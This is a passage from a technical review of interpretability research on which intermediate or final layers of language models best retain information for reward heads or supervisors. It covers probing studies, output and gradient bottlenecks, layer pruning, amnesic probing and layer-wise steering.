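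Kim also trained models with two separate stacks of layers, a record stack and a prediction stack that reads from it. In the version with 12 layers per stack, where every prediction layer reads the top of the record stack, the previous-token loss was 2.03 at the top of the record stack and 4.45 at the top of the prediction stack. Depth alone does not make the previous token hard to read, and the last layer of a stack can be a good place to read from if no prediction has to be made there. The record stack never became good at predicting, and a next-token probe on its top layer did little better than guessing from the current token. This design also predicted better than an ordinary transformer at equal compute, by 0.042 to 0.079 nats.

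These results come from small models and concern the previous token, which supervisors rarely need to know. They make premise 1 very plausible and show that premise 2 holds for at least one kind of information. They do not show that information about correctness or harmlessness fades in the same way. A model might well retain information about whether its answer is going wrong, because that helps predict what comes next.

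In larger models the decline is also less steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token in models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. The token was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around mid-depth. It then became partly readable again, but less so near the end. The final decline fits premise 1, but the dip in the middle shows that moving down from the last layer doesn't always make information easier to read.

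### What the last layers write

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026), by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, tracks the prediction through the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At every layer they trained a tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction to the logit lens. The directions in which this correction acts most strongly show where the state holds predictive information. The similarity of these directions between neighbouring layers rises through the lower layers, stays roughly level for most of the network, and falls near the top, which gives three phases.

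In the first phase, about 20% of the depth on average, the lens's top token matches the model's final prediction at 20% of positions, rising to 35%. In the middle phase, about 59% of the depth, the match rises to around 56%, while the plain logit lens finds the final token at only 3% to 10% of positions. In the last phase, about 21% of the depth, the plain logit lens's match rate jumps to between 30% and 50%. The model has largely narrowed down the next token before this phase, and the last layers mainly convert it into the form that the unembedding can decode. Their updates are up to ten times larger than earlier ones, are concentrated in fewer directions, and come mostly from the feed-forward blocks.

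The last phase takes up a nearly constant number of layers. In the Qwen models it did not get longer as depth increased, and in OLMo2 it grew by about one layer for every nine added. If this holds more widely, this specialised phase is a smaller share of a deep model than of a shallow one, and counting down from the top would be a better way to find a layer below it than applying a fixed percentage.

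All of this evidence is correlational, as Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge, and it tracks only the predicted token, not the other information in the state. A large update could damage that information, roughly as in the two-bit example. The final normalisation divides the state by its overall size, so when a few directions become very large, the rest shrinks in comparison and becomes more sensitive to noise. But large changes need not make anything harder to read. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the last layer turns hidden states by close to a right angle, while most middle layers turn them only slightly. If a layer rotated every state in the same way, a probe trained on the rotated states would do exactly as well as one trained on the original states. Only a probe carried over from the layer below would fail. The geometry therefore supports premise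 1 but does not settle premise 2.

### The softmax bottleneck and the gradient bottleneck

The information bottleneck concerns what a hidden state retains. Two other problems at the top of a language model are also called bottlenecks, and papers that argue for intermediate layers can easily cite evidence about them that does not apply. The softmax bottleneck limits which predictions a model can express, and the gradient bottleneck limits how much of its error signal gets back into the network.

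*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced the first of these output problems. If the final hidden states for $C$ different contexts form the rows of a matrix $H$ with $d$ columns, the logits are $H W_U^\top$, which has rank at most $d$ however large the vocabulary is. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank higher than $d+1$, no weights can reproduce it exactly.

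The limit is looser than it sounds. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision. The limit also applies only to the output of the unembedding. A reward model is unaffected because its head reads the hidden state directly, but a judge that writes its verdict in words uses the unembedding and is therefore subject to the limit.

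Godey and Artzi's own concern is the backward pass. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. For one position, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the logits is $g_z = p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. It has $V$ entries, often more than 100,000. To reach the transformer it has to pass through the unembedding:

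$$g_h = W_U^\top g_z$$

The result has only $d$ numbers, typically a few thousand. Any part of $g_z$ at right angles to all the columns of $W_U$ becomes zero and never reaches the layers below. Godey and Artzi found that the length of this lost part is 95% to 99% of the length of the full gradient in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models.

The compression is severe, but more than 1% to 5% of the gradient's length survives. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and a lost part of 95% leaves a surviving part of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}$, or 31%. At 99% lost, 14% survives. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi measured between the full gradient and its surviving part.

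To test whether it harms training, they trained eight models with the same six-layer transformer of width 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters, but limited the rank of the output layer to different values from 32 to 4,096. The lowest-rank model needed 11 billion tokens to reach a loss that the highest-rank model reached after 700 million, about 16 times as many. They also built a toy language in which every text repeats one random symbol. A model of width 576 learned it easily with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though weights that solve the task exist.

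Murugan (2026) replied in August with *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, which agrees that the output layer compresses the gradient but disputes that this is harmful. Lowering the output layer's rank both compresses the gradient further and restricts the predictions the model can make, so Murugan separated the two effects in a model with 2.3 million parameters. Halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.059 nats, while halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that never reaches the transformer still updates the unembedding, and removing it from that update raised the loss by 0.63 in an even smaller model. In the toy language, each of the 131,072 symbols appeared in only about five separate texts, so a shortage of independent examples could explain the failure.

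Murugan's models are tiny, and the effects may differ in larger ones. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a second output head that predicts by pointing to earlier tokens, which gives the error signal another path into the network. With 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary attention, the model with the extra head reached the final loss of the model without it 1.25 times faster. Godey and Artzi attribute this mainly to the better gradient path, but the extra head also makes copying easier in the forward pass, so the speedup alone cannot settle the dispute.

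The gradient bottleneck affects the signal that trains the weights. It could slow pretraining and so leave every layer somewhat worse than it might have been, but even if it is as harmful as claimed, it removes no information from the hidden state that a trained model computes for a given text. It also doesn't affect a reward model's training, where the gradient starts from a single number per answer, so there is no vocabulary-sized error to compress. Attaching a next-token loss to a lower layer would not avoid the bottleneck if it used the same unembedding, because the error would have to pass through the same matrix. Murugan tried extra prediction losses at intermediate layers, among several other routes for the error signal, and none of them reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

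## What probes find at each layer

Premise 3 is that upper-intermediate layers still hold the information a supervisor needs, in readable form. Researchers have been mapping what each layer holds since the early studies of BERT, a masked-word model that Google released in 2018. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that parts of speech become readable in lower layers than sentence structure, and that links between pronouns and names become readable in higher layers still. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) found surface features near the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning towards the top. Even in these early studies, the best layer to probe depended on the kind of information sought.

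### Text embeddings from every layer

Skean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for premise 3. They took text embeddings (one vector per text) from every layer of several kinds of network. Pythia and Llama 3 are decoder-only transformers, BERT reads text in both directions, and Mamba replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. They also included versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had modified to read in both directions. They tested the embeddings on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten involve classifying texts, for example by sentiment or intent, nine involve scoring how similar two sentences are, six involve clustering texts, four involve ranking candidate texts by relevance, and three involve detecting pairs with the same meaning.

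In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The best layer was often a middle one, and it beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percentage points on average.

Only some of these scores measure what a trained head could extract. The benchmark trains a small classifier for the ten classification tasks, but for the other 22 it compares the embeddings directly, usually by the angle between them. If a few directions grow very large near the top of the network, they dominate these comparisons, even when the other directions still hold the useful information. A linear head can learn to give the large directions little weight. The gains may therefore overstate how much a reward model would benefit from moving its head to an earlier layer. The classification tasks are the closer comparison because they also use a trained classifier.

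Rizwan and colleagues ran the same benchmark on newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and found a different pattern. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose through the early layers, fell at around 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. Ranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores mostly rose.

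They also built a test in which word overlap is misleading. Each item has a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words but means something else. A layer passes if it puts the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Models that had not been trained specifically for embeddings passed reliably only in the later layers, and on the harder of two datasets they often failed even there.

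Both studies' results cast doubt on using the last layer by default, but they differ on the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues' results fit premise 3 better than Skean and colleagues' do, because the premise covers layers from half to nine-tenths of the depth.

Some neuroscientists also report an advantage for intermediate layers. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) review 25 brain-imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and conclude that the studies support this advantage. Most of the studies fit a linear map from hidden states to brain activity, so they measure how well a layer predicts that activity, which is quite different from what a reward model needs.

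### Matrix-based entropy

The entropy with which Skean and colleagues explain their result measures how widely hidden states spread out. Put the states of $N$ tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and compute the dot product of every pair, $K = ZZ^\top$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ give the amount of variation along each of the main directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $p_i$ that sum to one, and the matrix-based entropy of order $\alpha$ is

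$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value they normally use, this becomes the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ of the shares. If four directions each have a quarter of the variation, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

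Entropy dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers, and more deeply in its larger versions, while BERT's entropy stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute this difference to training. They argue that predicting the next token leads a model to filter out detail in its middle layers, and that this filtering is less necessary when a model sees the whole text. Results from vision models partly support this explanation. AIM, an image transformer that predicts patches one after another, had a similar dip in entropy and was most accurate in its middle layers, while four image transformers with other training objectives became steadily more accurate towards the last layer.

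This explanation doesn't account for every result, though. Mamba also predicts the next token, yet its entropy is much flatter across layers. BERT's intermediate layers beat its last layer even though its entropy has no strong dip. Rizwan and colleagues found that entropy dipped roughly where their models' embeddings were weakest. One of their models, which attends in both directions, had weak middle layers but roughly constant entropy. So the training objective may well affect which layer is best, but low entropy is a poor way to find it.

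### Choosing a layer after seeing the scores

The best of many layers will usually score higher than one fixed layer, even if all the layers are equally good. Suppose the 24 layers of Pythia-410M have the same true quality on a task, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score among the 23 lower layers would then exceed the last layer's by about 1.9 points on average. Some lower layer would beat the last one in 23 tasks out of 24 on average, so noise alone could produce a result like the finding that one did so in nearly every task.

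Skean and colleagues describe no held-out data for choosing the layer, so some inflation is likely. It should be smaller than in this calculation, because neighbouring layers have similar states and face the same test examples, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over 32 tasks also cancels much of the remaining error. Selection could explain a good part of a 2-point gain, especially if the best layer is picked separately for each task, but hardly a 16-point gain. A fair comparison would use one set of examples to choose the layer and another to score it, which a developer with labelled data can easily do.

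### Where predictive information seems to peak

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, used a method they call InfoRidge to find the layer at which the last token's hidden state has the most information about the correct next token. They applied it to GPT-2 models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on question-answering and reasoning tasks.

The method is a relative of matrix-based entropy. For a sample of $N$ prompts, it builds one table $G_Z$ of similarities between the hidden states and another, $G_Y$, of similarities between the embeddings of the correct answers. It rescales each table so that its diagonal sums to one, then computes

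$$I(Z;Y) \approx H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_Z\circ G_Y), \qquad H(G) = -\operatorname{tr}(G\log G)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the tables entry by entry, with another rescaling afterwards. The estimate is high when prompts with different answers also have clearly different states.

Chang and colleagues describe the peak as lying in intermediate layers, but in the case they report in most detail it is very near the top. That case is the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on an arithmetic task. Each prompt gives nine terms of a sequence that goes up in equal steps and wraps around at some number, the modulus, with random noise attached to every term, and the model has to give the tenth. The model trained only on sequences with modulus 13, and the unfamiliar test sequences use other moduli from 5 to 25. They measured each layer's accuracy by having the model answer directly from that layer's state.

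| Layer of 12 | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 73% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41% |

The estimated information about the answer halves from layer 11 to layer 12, while accuracy hardly changes on either kind of sequence. The actual information cannot have halved on the familiar sequences, where the answer is equally likely to be any of 13 values and a state that always gives the right one must contain all $\log 13 \approx 2.56$ nats. The estimate uses only 50 to 100 examples and is far below that value at every layer. It would be exactly zero if all the states pointed in the same direction, so it could fall at layer 12 because the states there point in more similar directions. The drop is therefore better evidence about the geometry of the states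 than about what a trained head could read from them.

Accuracy on unfamiliar sequences is better evidence. It is 15 points higher at layer 10 than at the last layer, even though the intermediate state passes through an output head designed for the last layer. Chang and colleagues infer that the top layers memorise the training distribution while the layers below them generalise. This matters for reward models, which often have to score answers unlike those they trained on. But layer 10 is also 27 points less accurate on familiar sequences.

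The odd pattern at layers 8 and 9 also suggests a simpler process than generalisation. In the familiar sequences, which use modulus 13, the tenth term never repeats an earlier one. With the other moduli, it repeats one in about half of all possible sequences. A model that only copied an earlier term could therefore score 0% on familiar sequences and nearly 50% on unfamiliar ones, which is close to the results at layers 8 and 9. Copying could not explain all of the 57% at layer 10.

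The peak also depends on the model and the task. When Chang and colleagues cut GPT-2 Small to 8 layers and trained it on family-relationship puzzles, the estimate rose through the last layer. It had a shallow peak with 9 layers and a clear one with all 12. In a Llama model they deliberately overtrained, the estimate rose again in the last layers. When pretrained Qwen and Llama models summarized news articles, information about the whole target summary peaked much lower, in the early to intermediate layers.

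In another experiment, they froze the fine-tuned weights and trained only one multiplier per layer, which scales what that layer adds to the residual stream. The last layers' multipliers were lower when trained on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This result fits their interpretation and, unlike the information estimate, comes from changing what the layers contribute.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

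Most comparisons of layers use hidden states from text given to the model. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the hidden states of such prompt tokens with those of tokens the model generates. They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and averaged the hidden states over 128 generated tokens. They used a separate vision model to turn the images into vectors, then measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to similar images. Their score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated sets.

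For prompt tokens, the intermediate layers scored best, consistent with Skean and colleagues. For generated tokens, the score rose with depth and peaked in the later layers, in other models too. Wang and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that a late state mostly represents the next word, so averaging the states over a long description combines information about the words that describe the scene.

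They also found higher agreement for generated tokens than for prompt tokens, 0.410 against 0.184. Both figures come from the last layer, which is not the best one for prompt tokens, so the true gap is probably smaller.

It is unclear which of the two cases a reward model resembles. It usually reads an answer that another model wrote, so the answer is part of its input. But a decoder-only model computes the same state for a token whether it generated the token or is reading it, as long as the preceding text is the same. The difference between the two cases must therefore come from the text itself and how well it suits the model reading it.

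Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B read descriptions written by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think. As they averaged Qwen3's states over more tokens, agreement with the images first rose and then fell. One of the descriptions wrongly placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. OLMo3's states agreed better with the images when it read Qwen3's text than when it read its own. Wang and colleagues varied the layer only for a model's own text, so they did not test which layer is best for reading another model's answers. They also averaged over many tokens, while a standard reward head reads only the last one.

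### Signals that stay readable near the top

In *How Much is Left?* (July 2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in the model's own answer. In Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems, the probes' average error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The researchers note that Shahout and colleagues (2024), using a nonlinear probe on another model, found layers 8 to 15 the most informative for the same quantity.

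A probe that read all the layers at once did better than any single-layer probe. That could mean different layers hold different information about length, but the combined probe also has 37 times as many weights.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) gives exact probe scores for almost every layer. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoned in words about how to cross a small grid with walls. To find out which move a model favoured at a given token, the researchers cut off its reasoning there and made the model answer immediately. They then trained two probes, one linear and one with an extra layer of 1,024 units, to predict that move (up, down, left or right) from the token's hidden state. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

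In GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe reached 81.8% at its best layer and 79.5% at the highest layer tested, one below the last. In Qwen3.6, the linear probe fell only slightly, from 50.6% at its best layer to 49.9% near the top, while the larger probe fell from 62.6% to 54.2%. The upper layers might lose some information about the move that only a nonlinear probe could extract. A standard reward head is linear, so the linear probe's 0.7-point drop is the relevant one for it. The Qwen3.6 scores come from only 52 test runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

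The choice of token affected the probes' scores far more than the choice among the upper layers. The scores above are for tokens where an intermediate state, translated into the final layer's terms, gave high probability to words about direction. At random tokens, GPT-OSS-20B's linear probe reached 66.8% at its best layer, 15 points lower. In Qwen3.6, switching to random tokens also changed the linear probe's best layer to the highest layer tested.

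| Signal | Model | Tokens read | Best layer | Lead over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 embedding tasks (Skean and colleagues) | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba | Given text | Often near the middle | 2 to 16 points |
| Embedding tasks (Rizwan and colleagues) | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and others | Given text | Usually among the last few | Small or none in most tasks |
| Next term, familiar sequences (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | End of prompt | 11 and 12 of 12 | None |
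| Next term, unfamiliar sequences (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | End of prompt | 10 of 12 | 15 points |
| Similarity of images (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | Prompt | Intermediate | Shown only as a curve |
| Similarity of images (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | Generated, averaged | Late | Little or none |
| Remaining length (Merzouk and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Every answer token | Level across the upper third | Little or none |
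| Next move, linear probe (Dimofte and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B | Selected reasoning tokens | 17 (layers numbered 0 to 23) | 2.3 points over layer 22 |
| Next move, linear probe (Dimofte and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Selected reasoning tokens | 19 and 27 (layers numbered 0 to 39) | 0.7 points over layer 38 |
| Next move, larger probe (Dimofte and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Selected reasoning tokens | 27 (layers numbered 0 to 39) | 8.4 points over layer 38 |

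Premise 3 holds in most of these cases, since probes can read the signal from upper-intermediate layers, but they can often read it about as well from the last layers. The large gaps come from direct comparisons of embeddings and from unfamiliar data. The signals that barely decline are an answer's length and the next move. Predicting the next tokens requires both, so they are a weak test of whether the top layers obscure information that prediction does not need. Reward models are usually meant to score whether an answer is correct or harmful, and those signals could either decline or persist in the last layers.

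### What a probe can and cannot show

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks as a precise form of the randomised-label check on probes. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The hidden states cannot already contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High selectivity is a better sign than high real-task accuracy alone that the representation itself makes the property easy to read.

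Merzouk and colleagues used a related control on Llama-3.1-8B, training a probe with the correct lengths shuffled between examples. Its average error was 66.5 tokens, barely better than always guessing the median (70.2), while the same kind of probe trained on unshuffled lengths had an error of 34.5. The probe's accuracy therefore clearly depends on the states. But shuffled lengths follow no rule that a probe could memorise, so this control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's at revealing how much a probe can learn by itself.

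Researchers disagree about how large a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes because they can compute little themselves. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argue for whichever probe performs best, since the goal is to learn what the representation contains. In terms of usable information, each type of probe measures a different quantity, and the Qwen3.6 results show that the choice of probe can determine whether the upper layers appear to lose information. A layer comparison for reward heads should use a probe of the same form as the head, trained on a similar number of examples.

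A probe can also learn something that only correlates with the property. Merzouk and colleagues trained some length probes on a task where the model counts up or down to a given number, so the length follows directly from the prompt, and others on ordinary questions. Both kinds worked on their own data, but on other datasets the counting probes beat a constant guess in only 2 of 28 cases, compared with 29 of 44 for the others. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds a general signal, and a reward head could fail in the same way when answers change during training.

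A model may not use everything a probe can read. At the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, the length probe's prediction rose by 73 tokens on average. The model may have revised an internal estimate of how much it had left to write, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come before long continuations. Merzouk and colleagues also changed the length of the model's answers by steering along the probe's direction, but they did not compare this with steering along a random direction. Even with that comparison, steering could show only that the direction can affect length. To test whether the model normally relies on it, they would have to remove the natural activity along that direction and see what changes.

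A reward head needs the information only to be readable, so the distinction matters less there than in steering.

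## What removing layers and steering at different layers show

Probes can detect information in a model's layers, but they can't show whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes.

### Erasing a property from the hidden state

Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called amnesic probing, which erases one property and leaves the rest of the state as it was. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, for example one that reads a word's part of speech at some layer. The probe's weights define a direction $w$ of length 1. Subtracting the state's component along that direction,

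$$h \leftarrow h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

makes this probe useless. Other directions may still reveal the property, so the procedure trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. The altered state then passes through the rest of the network. If predictions get worse by more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, the model was using the property.

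Elazar and colleagues found no correlation in BERT between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much erasing that property hurt predictions. The earlier example with two bits shows how this can happen. A probe reads both $a$ and $b$ perfectly from the intermediate layer, but only $a$ helps predict the next token, so only erasing $a$ changes the prediction.

A property like $b$, the correctness bit, is the most promising kind for the argument about intermediate layers. If erasing it at a middle layer makes no difference to the output, there is no obvious reason for it to stay readable in the layers above. Amnesic probing can't show whether it does. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may damage other features that share the same directions.

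*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model doesn't use. The paper studies latent reasoning models, which feed a hidden state back in as the next input for a few positions before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. Other researchers had decoded what looked like a systematic search from these "latent thoughts" in a model called Coconut, on a task about following links in a graph. Aswal and colleagues found much the same pattern in a model without the feedback loop. Removing Coconut's latent thoughts lowered its accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On school arithmetic, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

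### Removing and swapping layers

A layer is easy to remove from a transformer because the residual stream can carry the state from the layer below straight to the layer above. Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both changes throughout GPT-2 and Pythia models, on a million tokens of text. For most layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Removing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after that swap. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so the order of neighbouring layers seems to matter fairly little there.

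Lad and colleagues suggest that processing ends with a "sharpening" stage, which removes obsolete features that would add noise to the prediction. This nearly states premise 2 directly. Their evidence is that, near the top of the network, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it. But a neuron can lower a token's probability without making an answer's correctness any harder to read.

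Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured how far it turns the last token's state:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_T^{(l)}\cdot h_T^{(l+n)}}{\lVert h_T^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert h_T^{(l+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

They removed the block with the smallest $d$, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the join between the remaining layers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2 models stayed close to their original accuracy until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Next-token loss instead rose steadily as they removed more layers.

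The easiest layers to remove were mostly deep ones, but the final layer was an exception. Blocks that included it turned the state by nearly the largest angle measured, and Gromov and colleagues advise never dropping it. They got nearly the same results more simply by removing layers from the second-to-last backwards and then fine-tuning.

### What the upper half does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the deep layers do. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' outputs little, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer.

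In a second experiment, they skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the top. This fits the gradient argument for premise 1, which says that the pressure to keep a record for later positions weakens in higher layers. In this experiment, the change seems to happen around the middle of the model, well below the last few layers.

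Csordás and colleagues found that the model did not rely on deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that needed more steps. When they trained small models from scratch on mathematics, the models that did not have to predict the question used more of their layers to work out the answer. The researchers think this is because those models used no capacity to predict unpredictable text. If so, the next-token objective partly explains why the upper half of the layers adds so little new computation.

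*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and training methods underuse their depth. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports that skipping layers it detects as inactive for a given token raises scores on some benchmarks.

### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Gromov and colleagues noticed that removing any layers hurt scores on school mathematics problems, even though MMLU scores hardly changed. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) confirmed this difference in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers from the intact versions. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution or other text.

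They then tried a more favourable setup, fine-tuning all the weights of pruned models on the same kind of mathematics problems as in the test.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | Not stated | 11.3% |

Removing layers harms long chains of reasoning even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers, while its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Removing a single layer gave mixed results. AIME accuracy collapsed in one evaluation, but in another the model still benefited from longer reasoning about as much as before. With two or three layers gone, longer reasoning no longer helped much, and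 fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not fix this. Pruned models often got stuck in loops, repeating one deduction or expressing doubt about the same step.

Length may explain part of this difference. If pruning makes the model fail at 1% of steps, a one-step answer is still right 99% of the time, but the chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. But length can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also asked 200 short questions, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially. The most important layers vary between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 of 28 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code.

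### What removal says about the last layers

None of these experiments shows that a removable layer destroys information, because a removal test measures only the model's own output. If a layer overwrites the bit $b$ and nothing above it uses $b$, removing that layer leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Removing a layer that adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and destroys nothing, has the same result.

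The final layer's importance supports premise 1 but provides little evidence about premise 2. The unembedding needs a state in a particular form, so a model without its final layer could fail even if the layer below contained everything a supervisor needs.

A more direct test would be to remove every layer above layer $l$ and train a new reward head on what is left, which is the same as training it on the output of layer $l$. Gromov and colleagues' pruned models differ from this because they keep the final layer and the original unembedding. Still, their MMLU results suggest that much of the knowledge needed to recognise a correct fact is available well before the final layer, as premise 3 requires. The results on mathematics are less encouraging. A reward head placed too low might miss computation it needs to check a solution.

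### Why steering at the last layer is weak

As noted earlier, a vector added at the last layer would shift the logits by a fixed amount if there were no final normalisation. With normalisation, the vector still pushes towards the same words. Suppose the normalisation divides the state by its root-mean-square size $\rho(h)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Put those constants on the diagonal of a matrix $G$, so that the logits are $z(h) = W_U G h/\rho(h)$. Then

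$$\begin{aligned} z(h+\alpha v) &= \frac{W_U G\,(h+\alpha v)}{\rho(h+\alpha v)} \\ &= \frac{\rho(h)}{\rho(h+\alpha v)}\,z(h) + \frac{\alpha}{\rho(h+\alpha v)}\,W_U G v \end{aligned}$$

The vector $W_U G v$ does not depend on the text. Context affects only the two fractions, which rescale the old logits and set the size of the shift. If the old logits keep their scale and the shift raises the logit of "happy" by 2 more than that of "sad", the odds of "happy" against "sad" rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, whatever the text.

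At a lower layer, the effect for small $\alpha$ is approximately

$$z \;\rightarrow\; z + \alpha\,J_l(x)\,v$$

where $J_l(x)$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to the state at layer $l$. It depends on the whole text $x$, so the same vector can favour different words in different sentences. Attention also carries the change to later positions. A vector added at the last layer can influence later positions only through the words the model picks.

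The last layer is a weak place to steer only when nothing processes its state afterwards. Latent reasoning models feed the final hidden state back into the bottom of the network, so later computation does use it. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), small edits to an early latent thought changed 21.5% to 24.1% of the answers, depending on the type of edit.

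### Layer sweeps

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, trains a linear probe on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones, then steers at the heads with the most accurate probes. Contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of texts, steers at a single layer. Hundia and colleagues limited their own sweep to layers 10 through 31 because earlier studies, including the one that introduced contrastive activation addition, had found steering weaker outside the middle layers.

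Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested steering at every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that takes text, sound and images. They added directions for joy, anger and sadness while the model wrote, and a separate classifier judged the emotion in the text. Counting layers from 0, joy's probability rose most at layer 18 (by 0.19), anger's at layer 17 (by 0.08) and sadness's at layer 20 (by 0.04). Effects were close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27.

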